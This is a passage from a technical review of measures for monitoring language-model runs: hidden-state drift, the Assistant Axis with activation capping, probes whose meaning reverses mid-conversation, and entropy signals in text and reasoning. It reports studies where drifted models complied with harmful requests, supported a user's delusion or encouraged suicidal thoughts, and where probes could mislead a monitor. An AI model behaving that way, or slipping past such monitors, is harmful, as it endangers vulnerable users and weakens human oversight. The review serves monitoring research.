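The attention measures probably reflect mainly the length of the input. If a model spreads its attention evenly, going from 20 tokens to 2,000 raises the entropy by 4.6 nats, regardless of their content. To compare inputs of different lengths, Wei and colleagues padded the shorter attention distribution with near-zero values. With this padding, the Jensen–Shannon drift between uniform attention over 20 tokens and uniform attention over 2,000 would be about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.693. The measured values were already about 0.67 to 0.68 in the first round and settled near 0.69. They were almost the same for different models, at 0.686 in round 3 for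 Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Falcon3-7B. Wei and colleagues interpret this plateau as "attention locking", after which hallucinations become hard to correct, but a measure this close to its maximum would level off anyway.

The link to hallucination is also weak. After a single snippet, the detector already classified 78% to 96% of answers as hallucinations, depending on the model and the type of snippet. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer failed any of three automatic tests. One of these checked for facts that were not in the reference answers, so true additions could count too. All the reported rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a sample of 50 questions, although TruthfulQA has 817.

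Some of the output scores also look wrong. In round 15, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have identical values on all ten scores, to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different models. The cause could be a copying error, or the scoring may have included the snippets along with the answers.

Even if the scores were sound, drift and hallucinations could both rise because each round adds more text. A better test would check whether, within the same round, hidden states had drifted further for wrong answers than for right ones. Wei and colleagues claim to have causal evidence that drift increases the risk of hallucination, but their experiment varies the context rather than the drift itself.

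### Whether more movement means worse output

Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that drift grows slowly even in stable runs, and that larger models stay coherent while drifting. In their tests, D_t helped identify highly repetitive runs, but repetition is only one kind of failure. Good writing may even require some drift. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used text embeddings to compare human and model writing over time. The human writing changed more in meaning in about 68% to 80% of matched pairs, while the model writing usually changed more in vocabulary.

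On reasoning tasks, more movement sometimes goes with correct answers. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions, competition math and route-planning problems. They divided each written chain of reasoning into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment. With N segments, they computed

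net change = ‖last segment − first segment‖ / N

cumulative change = sum of ‖segment n − segment n−1‖

and averaged the results over all layers. A third measure, aligned change, is the average cosine between each segment-to-segment step and the overall movement from first to last. It is high when the states move fairly directly towards where they end up.

| Measure | Correlation with a correct answer | AUROC |
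|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Aligned change | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Cumulative change | −0.38 | 0.74 (lower is better) |

Correct reasoning therefore tended to end further from its starting point, relative to its length, and to wander less on the way, so larger drift does not always mean worse output.

Length may explain part of this result. Net change is divided by the number of segments, while cumulative change is summed over them, so shorter reasoning tends to score better on both. It also tends to score better on aligned change, which equals 1/√(N − 1) for N segments if the steps are equally long and go in unrelated directions. That is 0.5 for 5 segments and 0.25 for 17. Vilas and colleagues cite earlier findings that long, highly varied reasoning is less often correct. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length would show how much information the hidden states add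 beyond length.

Other studies of reasoning also find no simple relationship between hidden-state drift and correctness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning model's hidden states changed more over time in correct answers than in incorrect ones, but the difference was much weaker in a model without reasoning training and on questions that mainly test knowledge. In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026), a version of Qwen3-1.7B did part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Drift was similar for correct and incorrect answers, but they differed in their progress along the hidden states of a worked solution, which a monitor would not normally have.

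### Movement in a known direction

A distance adds up changes of every kind. An alternative is to choose a direction v that corresponds to some property of the output and measure only the movement along it. If v has length 1, the position along it is the projection

p_t = h_t · v

Suppose a state has moved 10 units at right angles to v, perhaps because the topic changed. If it also moves 1 unit along v, the distance D_t rises only from 10 to 10.05, but the projection onto v changes by 1. The projection also shows which way the state has moved along v, which the distance does not.

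Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its default character, the helpful assistant it was trained to be. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's thinking mode turned off. Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role it answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 responses. A judge model removed those that did not express the role. The team then averaged the hidden states over all response tokens to get one vector per role, and did the same for responses in the model's default character. The axis is the difference between two averages:

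Assistant Axis = average state as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A high projection onto the axis means that the model is close to its default character. The axis resembles the main direction along which the role vectors differ, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. The roles fall in a similar order along that main direction in all three models, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

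On responses from a large set of real chats, the main directions of variation between roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states. Lu and colleagues think most of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the response. A simple measure of distance between hidden states would include all of this remaining variation.

### Drift away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues measured how the projection changes during a conversation by having a second model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They repeated this with three different models as the user and averaged the projection at each turn.

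The models stayed close to their default character when helping with code. They mostly did so when helping with writing too, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it to write in particular voices. The models moved well away from their default character in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user.

The model's projection seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, so this drift does not look like a gradual wearing down. An embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far the projection moved from the previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner experience moved it away.

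The hidden states can also drift back toward normal. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who dealt in insider information. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts.

Fifteen turns may be too few to show that coding is safe from drift. Ding and colleagues found changes in how models presented themselves after much longer coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one barely changed over 1,500 steps. But they measured these changes with judge scores, and a model that names a favorite programming language has not necessarily moved far along the Assistant Axis.

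### Harmful replies and limits on the drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant end was linked to harmful behavior in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned a role and the model answered an unrelated question. In the second, the user asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied in the second turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

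A low projection shows that the model has left its usual character, but it is weak evidence of which character the model has adopted and does not show that a reply will be harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon. The test also used roles assigned at the start, so it is only indirect evidence about models that drift during an ordinary conversation.

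A few case studies with simulated users give more direct evidence. As Qwen's hidden states moved away from the assistant end, it began to support a user's delusion that they were awakening an AI. In another conversation, Llama's hidden states moved away gradually, and it eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Limiting movement along the axis reduced this behavior. The method, activation capping, changes a state only if its projection falls below a minimum τ:

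h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the formula raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding 2 units of v, and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from their earlier role-play responses and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make the models adopt harmful roles, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Without the cap, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35%. The team chose the settings using these same kinds of tests, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. In the case studies, replaying the same user messages with the cap led to more careful replies. Both results suggest that position on the axis affects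 behavior rather than only correlating with it. Marwah and colleagues describe their index, D_t, as correlational and report no comparable experiment.

### Directions that change their meaning

A projection is useful only if the direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction's meaning can change within a few turns. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to find a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. In some training examples, they told the model to give the opposite of the true answer, so that the direction would represent whether an answer was true and not just whether it was the expected reply.

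The direction separated true from false answers to new questions at the start of a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about being conscious. The direction still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed for questions about the model's own consciousness, scoring false answers as true. The model's accuracy on those questions also fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

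Someone else had written most of these conversations, but the reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the projection swung back and forth as the model took each side. This suggests the change comes from the role the model is playing at that moment. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models could miss it.

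A monitor that checked the direction only on general facts would have missed the problem. The Assistant Axis could have a similar problem, because it comes from answers to single questions but a monitor would use it late in long conversations. To test this, judges could compare replies with the same projection at turn 1 and turn 100 and rate whether they are equally close to the model's usual character.

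## Token entropy in open-ended text

Unlike distances between hidden states, token entropy has an obvious healthy value, at least for a model that is supposed to imitate human writing. Such a model's entropy should be about the same on its own text as on human text. It can drift above or below that level, and the direction depends largely on how the developer trained the model and how the operator samples from it.

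### Why entropy should stay level

The entropy rate of a text is its average entropy per word, given everything that came before each word. Human writing seems to have a roughly constant entropy rate, so someone who has read an article up to its last page should find that page about as hard to predict as the first. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human text, so the evidence for this comes from the log loss of models:

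log loss on human text = entropy of human text + the model's excess loss

The excess loss is never negative, so the log loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and a better model gives a tighter bound. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured log loss at each position over about 1,000 tokens of human text. The loss stayed mostly flat or fell slightly, which is consistent with a constant entropy rate.

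If a model has learned to write like this, its entropy over its own text should be just as steady and about equal to its log loss. The difference is the entropy calibration error:

entropy calibration error = average entropy over the model's own text − log loss on human text

The error is the model's average token entropy on its own text, measured in free generation, minus its average on human text, measured with teacher forcing. If a model averages 3.0 nats on its own text and 2.6 on human text, the error is 0.4 nats. A positive error means the model is too uncertain and its text tends towards incoherence, while a negative error means it is too certain and its text tends towards repetition.

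The error is an average over many prompts, so opposite errors can cancel out. A model whose entropy is 1 nat too high on half of its prompts and 1 nat too low on the other half would have an error of zero. A well-calibrated model can therefore still produce individual runs with entropy that is too high or too low.

### The early evidence and the worst case

Braverman and colleagues measured how far entropy had moved from log loss after 700 generated words, using more than 500 runs. They reported the results as perplexities:

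| Model | Perplexity on human text | Same measure on its own text | Increase in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank (a small news corpus) | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM trained on Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer trained on Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2's rise from 23.7 to 61.2 is thus a rise from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. The other transformer's rise was less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect depends on more than the type of network. GPT-2's training data was not public, so the team used several *New York Times* articles as the human text. Some of GPT-2's increase could therefore come from its output shifting from news to less predictable kinds of web text.

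Cao and colleagues summarize the 2019 paper's bound on this gap as

gap at step t ≤ ε + √(ε × t)

where ε is the model's excess loss per token. If ε is 0.01 nats, the gap can be up to 1.01 nats at step 100 and 3.17 nats at step 1,000. This short version leaves out a factor for the size of the vocabulary. The original bound concerns the average over a text of T words from a vocabulary of M:

average gap ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

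The bound on the gap assumes that all texts have the same length and that the average excess loss is at most ε. It applies after a little uniform randomness is mixed into the model, so that no text has a probability close to zero. For 1,000 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 48 nats. This does not restrict the gap, since entropy over 50,000 words cannot exceed 10.8 nats. To guarantee a gap below half a nat, ε would have to be about one millionth of a nat.

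Braverman and colleagues give an example of how a nearly perfect model could fail this badly. Suppose a model writes exactly like a human, except that at each word it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random words. With T = 1,000, its log loss on human text is at most about 0.001 nats per word worse than a perfect model's, a difference that few evaluations would detect. But by the thousandth word, 63% of its runs have turned into gibberish.

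The example also shows why a curve of average entropy can be misleading. The average over all runs would rise smoothly, even though each run stays healthy until it suddenly degrades.

### Base models sampled in full

The 2019 results might have reflected a weakness of early models. Cao and colleagues tested this on 19 base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. The models came from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion).

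Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of the human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem where there was one. The team used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset and limited the output to 1,024 tokens. They sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1, so even very unlikely tokens could come up.

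Entropy rose throughout the runs while log loss on the human text stayed nearly flat. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on articles and stories, but the larger models did better on code.

The researchers summarized the effect of size with a scaling exponent:

calibration error ∝ (number of parameters)^exponent

An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference. The exponents averaged about −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have an error about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code. Newer families improved faster with size:

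| Dataset | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.089 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families benefited from a late stage of pretraining on cleaner and less varied data. They can't confirm this, because only Pythia's developers published the details of how they trained their models.

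### Rare tokens as an explanation

The predictions in the last column come from a deliberately simple model of how runs go wrong. Human text contains a huge number of rare words and ideas, and a language model has to give each of them some probability. Occasionally it samples one that appeared only once in its training data. It has not learned how to continue from there, and because the token stays in its context, its later predictions become much more uncertain.

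If this happens with a small probability q at each step and raises entropy by C nats, the average entropy at step t is approximately

entropy at the start + q × t × C

With q at 1 in 5,000 and C at 5 nats, about 18% of runs have derailed by step 1,000, and the average entropy has risen by 0.9 nats.

More training data makes derailment rarer, because the model sees many rare tokens a second time. But more data also contains new rare tokens. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly word frequencies fall off. If the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, then with m training tokens

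q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

In the code dataset, α is 1.5, so ten times as much data would reduce q by 54%. In the story dataset, α is 1.114, so the same increase would reduce q by only 21%.

The predictions fit the measured exponents fairly well, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are few. The prediction for the Wikipedia articles means little, because the formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, which requires an α above 1, and α for those articles is 0.918. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, whereas the experiment compares models by their number of parameters. A more direct test would check whether entropy jumps after rare tokens in individual runs.

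A monitor needs different alarms for a slow rise in entropy and a sudden jump. The published curves are averages over 5,000 runs and could result from either pattern in individual runs. If the rare-token account is right, a monitor should compare the entropy of the last few dozen tokens with that of the tokens just before them, and tracking the long-term trend would add little.

### What high and low entropy look like

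Cao and colleagues also sorted excerpts written by the base model Qwen2.5-14B by their entropy and printed random examples from the bottom, middle and top of the range:

| Average entropy | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.8 nats | A numbered list of storm names, an article about an episode of *The Office*, the history of a Japanese battleship |
| About 2.5 nats | Fluent encyclopedia prose |
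| 4.9 to 7.6 nats | Broken sentences, fragments of web code, random characters |

Samples at both ends of the entropy range also scored worst on an automatic measure of similarity to human text. High entropy seems to be a fairly clear sign of trouble in this setting. Low entropy is more ambiguous, because the low-entropy excerpts were either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data. An alarm for low entropy would therefore go off when a model correctly recites a software license or a well-known poem.

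Mid-range entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one of the fluent excerpts, a game show debuts on August 13 and a showcase follows "the following evening on August 19". The dates contradict each other, even though the model's entropy was normal.

### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

Few people use language models the way these experiments did. Operators usually lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens, and developers train the model further to follow instructions. These changes reduce entropy and generally increase log loss.

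The four-word example "So long and thanks for" shows why. Its entropy is 1.21 nats at a temperature of 1. If people choose each next word as often as the model predicts, the log loss is also 1.21 and the calibration error is zero. At a temperature of 0.5, entropy falls to 0.93 but log loss rises to 1.32, so the calibration error is −0.39. Log loss rises because people still write "your" or "that" 23% of the time, while the model now gives those words a combined probability of only about 9%.

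A base model has too much entropy, so a moderate reduction in temperature can bring its error to zero. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. The temperature that removed the error was similar for models of different sizes, as expected if they were about equally miscalibrated to begin with. Lowering the temperature always raised log loss, which they treat as a loss of diversity, meaning that the model covers less of what people actually write.

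Instruction tuning had a similar effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, it reduced entropy more in larger models, and the largest went from too uncertain to too certain, with entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to increase calibration error. The team suspects a fault in how the software splits text into tokens for those models, so it is unclear whether this exception is real.

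Text statistics give weak support for the idea that deployed models are too predictable. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates entropy from the words without access to the model's probabilities, reports that text from the Mistral and Blablador services had less entropy per word than a corpus of American English. However, these estimates are sensitive to sample size.

The trade-off with log loss may be avoidable. A temperature applied to whole texts would calibrate entropy without raising log loss, but computing it would require summing over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that entropy could be calibrated without this trade-off, using a feasible amount of computation, if one could accurately predict the entropy of the text that follows each candidate token. Their procedure is impractical as it stands because it needs a separate predictor for every step and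 every token in the vocabulary.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a method based on the same idea that requires less computation. The method estimates the entropy of the next few tokens for a small number of candidates and uses the estimates to adjust the candidates' probabilities. Judge models rated the resulting stories and summaries above those from the usual sampling methods. Entropy is likely to be less useful for monitoring when such a method is in use, because the software already holds it near a target. A run could then drift off task while its entropy looks normal.

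### The branching factor

Excluding unlikely tokens can even reverse the trend in entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tracked what they call the branching factor:

branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

The branching factor is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 12 corresponds to an entropy of 2.48 nats, and a factor of 1.2 corresponds to 0.18 nats.

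In one study, researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories of up to 1,024 tokens. In most cases the branching factor fell as the output got longer, even in base models. Cao and colleagues had found the opposite in base models from the same two families.

The difference probably comes from the sampling method. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the four-word example, this removes "that" and lowers the entropy from 1.21 to 1.01 nats. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, so the effect can be much larger. Top-p sampling also stops the model from drawing most of the rare tokens that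 might derail it.

In their accuracy tests, discarding unlikely tokens helped the base model more than the instruction-tuned one. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 1, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored 72.0% with top-p sampling and 63.5% with full sampling. The instruction-tuned version scored 77.5% and 75.9%, respectively.

Tuned models had a much lower branching factor from the start, and often had only one realistic option for the next token. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, which corresponds to a drop in entropy of 0.7 to 1.6 nats. In some cases, it fell from about 12 to 1.2 at the beginning of the output.

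### Why the number of options shrinks

Yang and colleagues investigated why the branching factor falls by replacing the beginning of an output with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models, which suggests that a model's predictions become more certain because they are conditioned on its own output. The branching factor fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens.

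The recovery also suggests that derailment need not be permanent, contrary to the simple rare-token model. Under top-p sampling, at least, a model can return to low entropy after a stretch of nonsense. The branching factor does not measure the quality of the text it then writes.

Unexpected information had a similar effect. The team gave models a task and a partial plan, then a message about what had happened. When the message invalidated part of the plan, the branching factor was higher than when everything had gone as expected. The increase was smaller in heavily tuned models. A rise in entropy can therefore be a reasonable response to unexpected information, and a monitor should take into account what has just entered the context.

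The effect of tuning seems to depend partly on how an answer begins. In another experiment, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of the text, but a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped soon afterwards. A few typical opening words, such as "Sure", may be enough to make a base model's range of continuations as narrow as a tuned model's.

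The effect of each tuning stage varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and training on human preferences reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%, so it would be hard to guess a model's normal entropy from a description of its training.

The branching factor depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Yang and colleagues advise against comparing raw values across model families. Their estimates are somewhat low because 50 samples miss some rare, high-entropy outputs.

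### Small tuned models with greedy decoding

Tuned models do not all become more certain as they write. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, tested four tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA with greedy decoding. They compared entropy in the first and last fifths of the answers:

| Model | Answer length in tokens | First fifth | Last fifth |
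|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 360 | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 133 | 0.508 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

Entropy fell in two models and roughly doubled in the other two, although all four answered the same kind of question with the same decoding method.

This is weak evidence about the models' usual behavior. The paper describes the lengths as averages over the benchmark's 790 questions, but the maximum memory use it reports for each model is exactly what an answer of that length would need. The longest answers should have needed more. The table may therefore describe a single answer per model, in which case DeepSeek's fall would be calculated from about five tokens at each end of one short answer.

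Adeseye and colleagues also link these patterns to truthfulness, because Gemma had the highest entropy and hallucinated the most. But the four models they compared differ in many other ways, so the results can't establish such a link. Comparing true and false answers from the same model would be more informative.

Token entropy is uneven in their figures. Llama's averaged 0.57 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.72. At least a tenth of its tokens had almost zero entropy, and another tenth were above 1.57 nats. One uncertain token is therefore normal, so an alarm should respond to an average over many tokens.

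### Setting a normal range

When text is sampled from a base model's full token distribution, failures tend to be incoherent, with rising entropy. A tuned or greedily decoded model is more likely to fail with falling entropy, which often collapses in a repetition loop. Results from Gemma and Qwen show that these are only tendencies, so an alarm should detect both rises and falls in entropy.

Normal token entropy varies between models. Fluent text from the base model Qwen2.5-14B had an entropy of about 2.5 nats, while a tuned Llama may start at 0.2. A rise to 1.5 nats could mean something has gone badly wrong in the tuned model, but the same value would be low for the base model. The Fatigue Index uses a fixed band of 3.8 to 5.0, which would class both models as abnormal even when they are writing well.

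The task also affects the branching factor. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, giving the model more of a news article generally lowered the branching factor, but giving it a longer list of forbidden words could raise it. To set a normal range for entropy, an operator would therefore need healthy runs from the same model, on similar prompts and with the same decoding settings. The operator could average each run's entropy over perhaps 50 tokens and use the middle 95% of those averages at each step as the normal range. A new version of the model would need a new range, even if its answers looked much the same.

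Log loss on human text is a poor substitute for such runs when the model is tuned. It shows what the entropy should be if the goal is to imitate human writing, but users of an assistant may prefer more predictable answers, in which case a negative calibration error is normal.

Some providers reveal only the probability of each token the model chose, which is not enough to calculate entropy at a single step. But over a longer stretch, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens approaches the average entropy. Yang and colleagues found this approximation practical after roughly 20 tokens. It works only if the model samples from the same distribution that the probabilities describe. Under greedy decoding, the estimate is too low. In the four-word example, it would be 0.81 nats, while the true entropy is 1.21.

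## Token entropy in reasoning traces and agent runs

Reasoning models and agents usually finish with a checkable answer, so researchers can directly compare the entropy of right and wrong runs more easily than with essays or stories. But setting a normal range for average entropy works less well here than for open-ended text, because a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the entropy.

### Where the entropy is

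Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, measured the entropy of 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) working on math and science questions. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Among the 20% with the highest entropy, the most frequent words were mainly transitions such as "Wait" and "But", where the model may turn to a different line of argument. They counted only complete English words, so the counts don't show how often the model was uncertain about a number or a symbol.

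The average entropy of a reasoning trace (the written working) roughly measures how often high-entropy tokens occur. Suppose one token in 20 has an entropy of 2 nats and the rest have 0.02, for an average of 0.12. After about 9,500 tokens, the share of high-entropy tokens rises to three in 20 for the next 512 tokens. The average over those 512 tokens is 0.32, but the average over the whole run only rises from 0.12 to 0.13, so anyone monitoring only the whole-run average would miss the change.

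Guan and colleagues compare the two averages:

deviation index = average entropy of the last 512 tokens / average entropy of all tokens so far

In the example, the index is about 2.5. When the index exceeds 2.0, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. This raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 7.9 percentage points on eight models with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, and shortened the output by less than a tenth.

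Some of that gain may come from answering before the token limit, since a run still reasoning at the limit may never give an answer. The largest gain was on the 32-billion-parameter model, which the team used to compare settings. On graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.5 points. Stopping the same number of runs at random points would show how much the timing of the alarm matters.

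### Uncertainty about the final answer

"Entropy" can also mean uncertainty about the final answer. To estimate this, an experimenter pauses the run after a reasoning step, has the model finish the solution several times, and counts the answers:

answer entropy = −Σ (share of samples giving an answer) × ln(that share)

Uncertainty about the next token can differ from uncertainty about the final answer. After "so the total is", the next token may be highly uncertain because the model could write a number, a formula or a line break, even though every continuation ends in 18. In another case, the next token may be certain to be an equals sign while the final answers split between 18 and 24. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hybrid method from earlier work that takes less compute. It forces the reasoning to end and measures the entropy of the next tokens.

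Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tracked answer entropy from step to step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 300 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test, writing one solution of up to 512 tokens for each. After every step, the model completed the solution five more times. With five samples, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if one differs, and 1.33 if two agree and the other three all differ. Here are three possible series:

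| Series | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total fall | Number of rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Unsteady | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Certain throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two series fall by the same amount, but in the second the samples agree less after step 3 than after step 2. Zhao calls a series monotone if it never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, so the first and third are monotone.

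Of the 221 monotone solutions, 152 (68.8%) were correct, compared with 37 (46.8%) of the other 79, an odds ratio of 2.5. The size of the total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (ρ = −0.06). Monotonicity alone is still a weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.591.

Larger runs with the same model showed that accuracy drops further with each additional rise:

| Test | No rises | One | Two | Three or more |
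|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH-500, 500 harder problems | 63.7% | 43.4% | 24.2% | 9.7% |

Mistral-7B also did better on monotone solutions in a run of 300 GSM8K problems, at 72.3% against 37.6%.

In the first experiment, the model solved only 63% of the 300 problems, which is odd because Zhao drew them at random from a test on which it solved about 90%. Three reruns with other random seeds had higher accuracy, and the gap between the groups averaged 9.1 points in those, instead of 21.9. The odds ratio was more consistent, at about 3.1 on the full GSM8K test and 4.0 on MATH-500, so the link doesn't seem to depend on whatever went differently in the first experiment.

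### Why the shape predicts more than the size

Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy series matters and the size of the fall does not. A simpler explanation is that many monotone series are flat. On an easy problem, all five samples may agree from the first step, so the entropy never rises and the total fall is zero. Such solutions are usually correct, so they would make monotone series look reliable while weakening any link between a large fall and a correct answer.

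Sampling noise can also make measured entropy rise when the model's uncertainty hasn't changed. If the model had a 90% chance of giving one answer and a 10% chance of giving another at every step, entropy measured from five samples would rise between two steps about 27% of the time. A rise may therefore show only that the model was somewhat unsure all along. Entropy also has more chances to rise in longer solutions. In the first experiment, 81.2% of solutions with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more.

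Zhao tried to control for difficulty using the lengths of the question and the solution, and the agreement between three separately written solutions. The odds ratio was still 2.37. But agreement between three solutions is a coarse measure of difficulty. Comparing solutions with the same average answer entropy would better test whether shape adds anything.

Tracking answer entropy takes about 1,500 tokens per problem, while the solution itself takes about 235. Writing three full solutions and keeping the problems on which they agree most takes 831. When both methods kept the same 73.7% of problems, accuracy was 70.6% with the three solutions and 68.8% with entropy monotonicity. That difference is too small to mean much, but tracking entropy uses more tokens for no clear advantage. It can give an answer earlier, since using only the first two changes in entropy still left a gap of 16.7 points.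 However, it needs answers that software can match, such as numbers. For longer answers, one would have to group the samples by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

### Confidence at later steps

Zhao also tested whether token probabilities become a better guide to the final answer as the model gets closer to it. The test used expected calibration error, which groups solutions by confidence and measures the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its solutions that are correct. The error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, so confidence appeared to become less reliable.

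The confidence score barely varied, though. At the first step it lay between 0.802 and 0.818 for all 300 problems. Since 63% of the solutions were correct, the error was 0.816 minus 0.63. Only 25 or 42 solutions were long enough to have an eighth step (two tables in the paper disagree), and an error of 0.312 there means that about half of them were correct. The rise in error therefore mainly shows that longer solutions were wrong more often, and is weak evidence that confidence deteriorates within a solution.

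### Falling token entropy in correct reasoning

A fall in token entropy may also indicate that a run is settling on an answer. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares right and wrong traces on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. After an initial period of exploration, the running average of token entropy usually fell clearly in correct traces and fell less in wrong ones. Some of this difference may reflect difficulty, because the paper pools traces from all the problems and hard problems produce a disproportionate share of the wrong ones. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would avoid this, but the paper shows only one such pair.

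They then turned the pattern into a training reward. Each fall in entropy from one token to the next counts towards a score:

score = Σ max(previous entropy − current entropy − 0.01, 0) / ln(number of reasoning tokens + 1)

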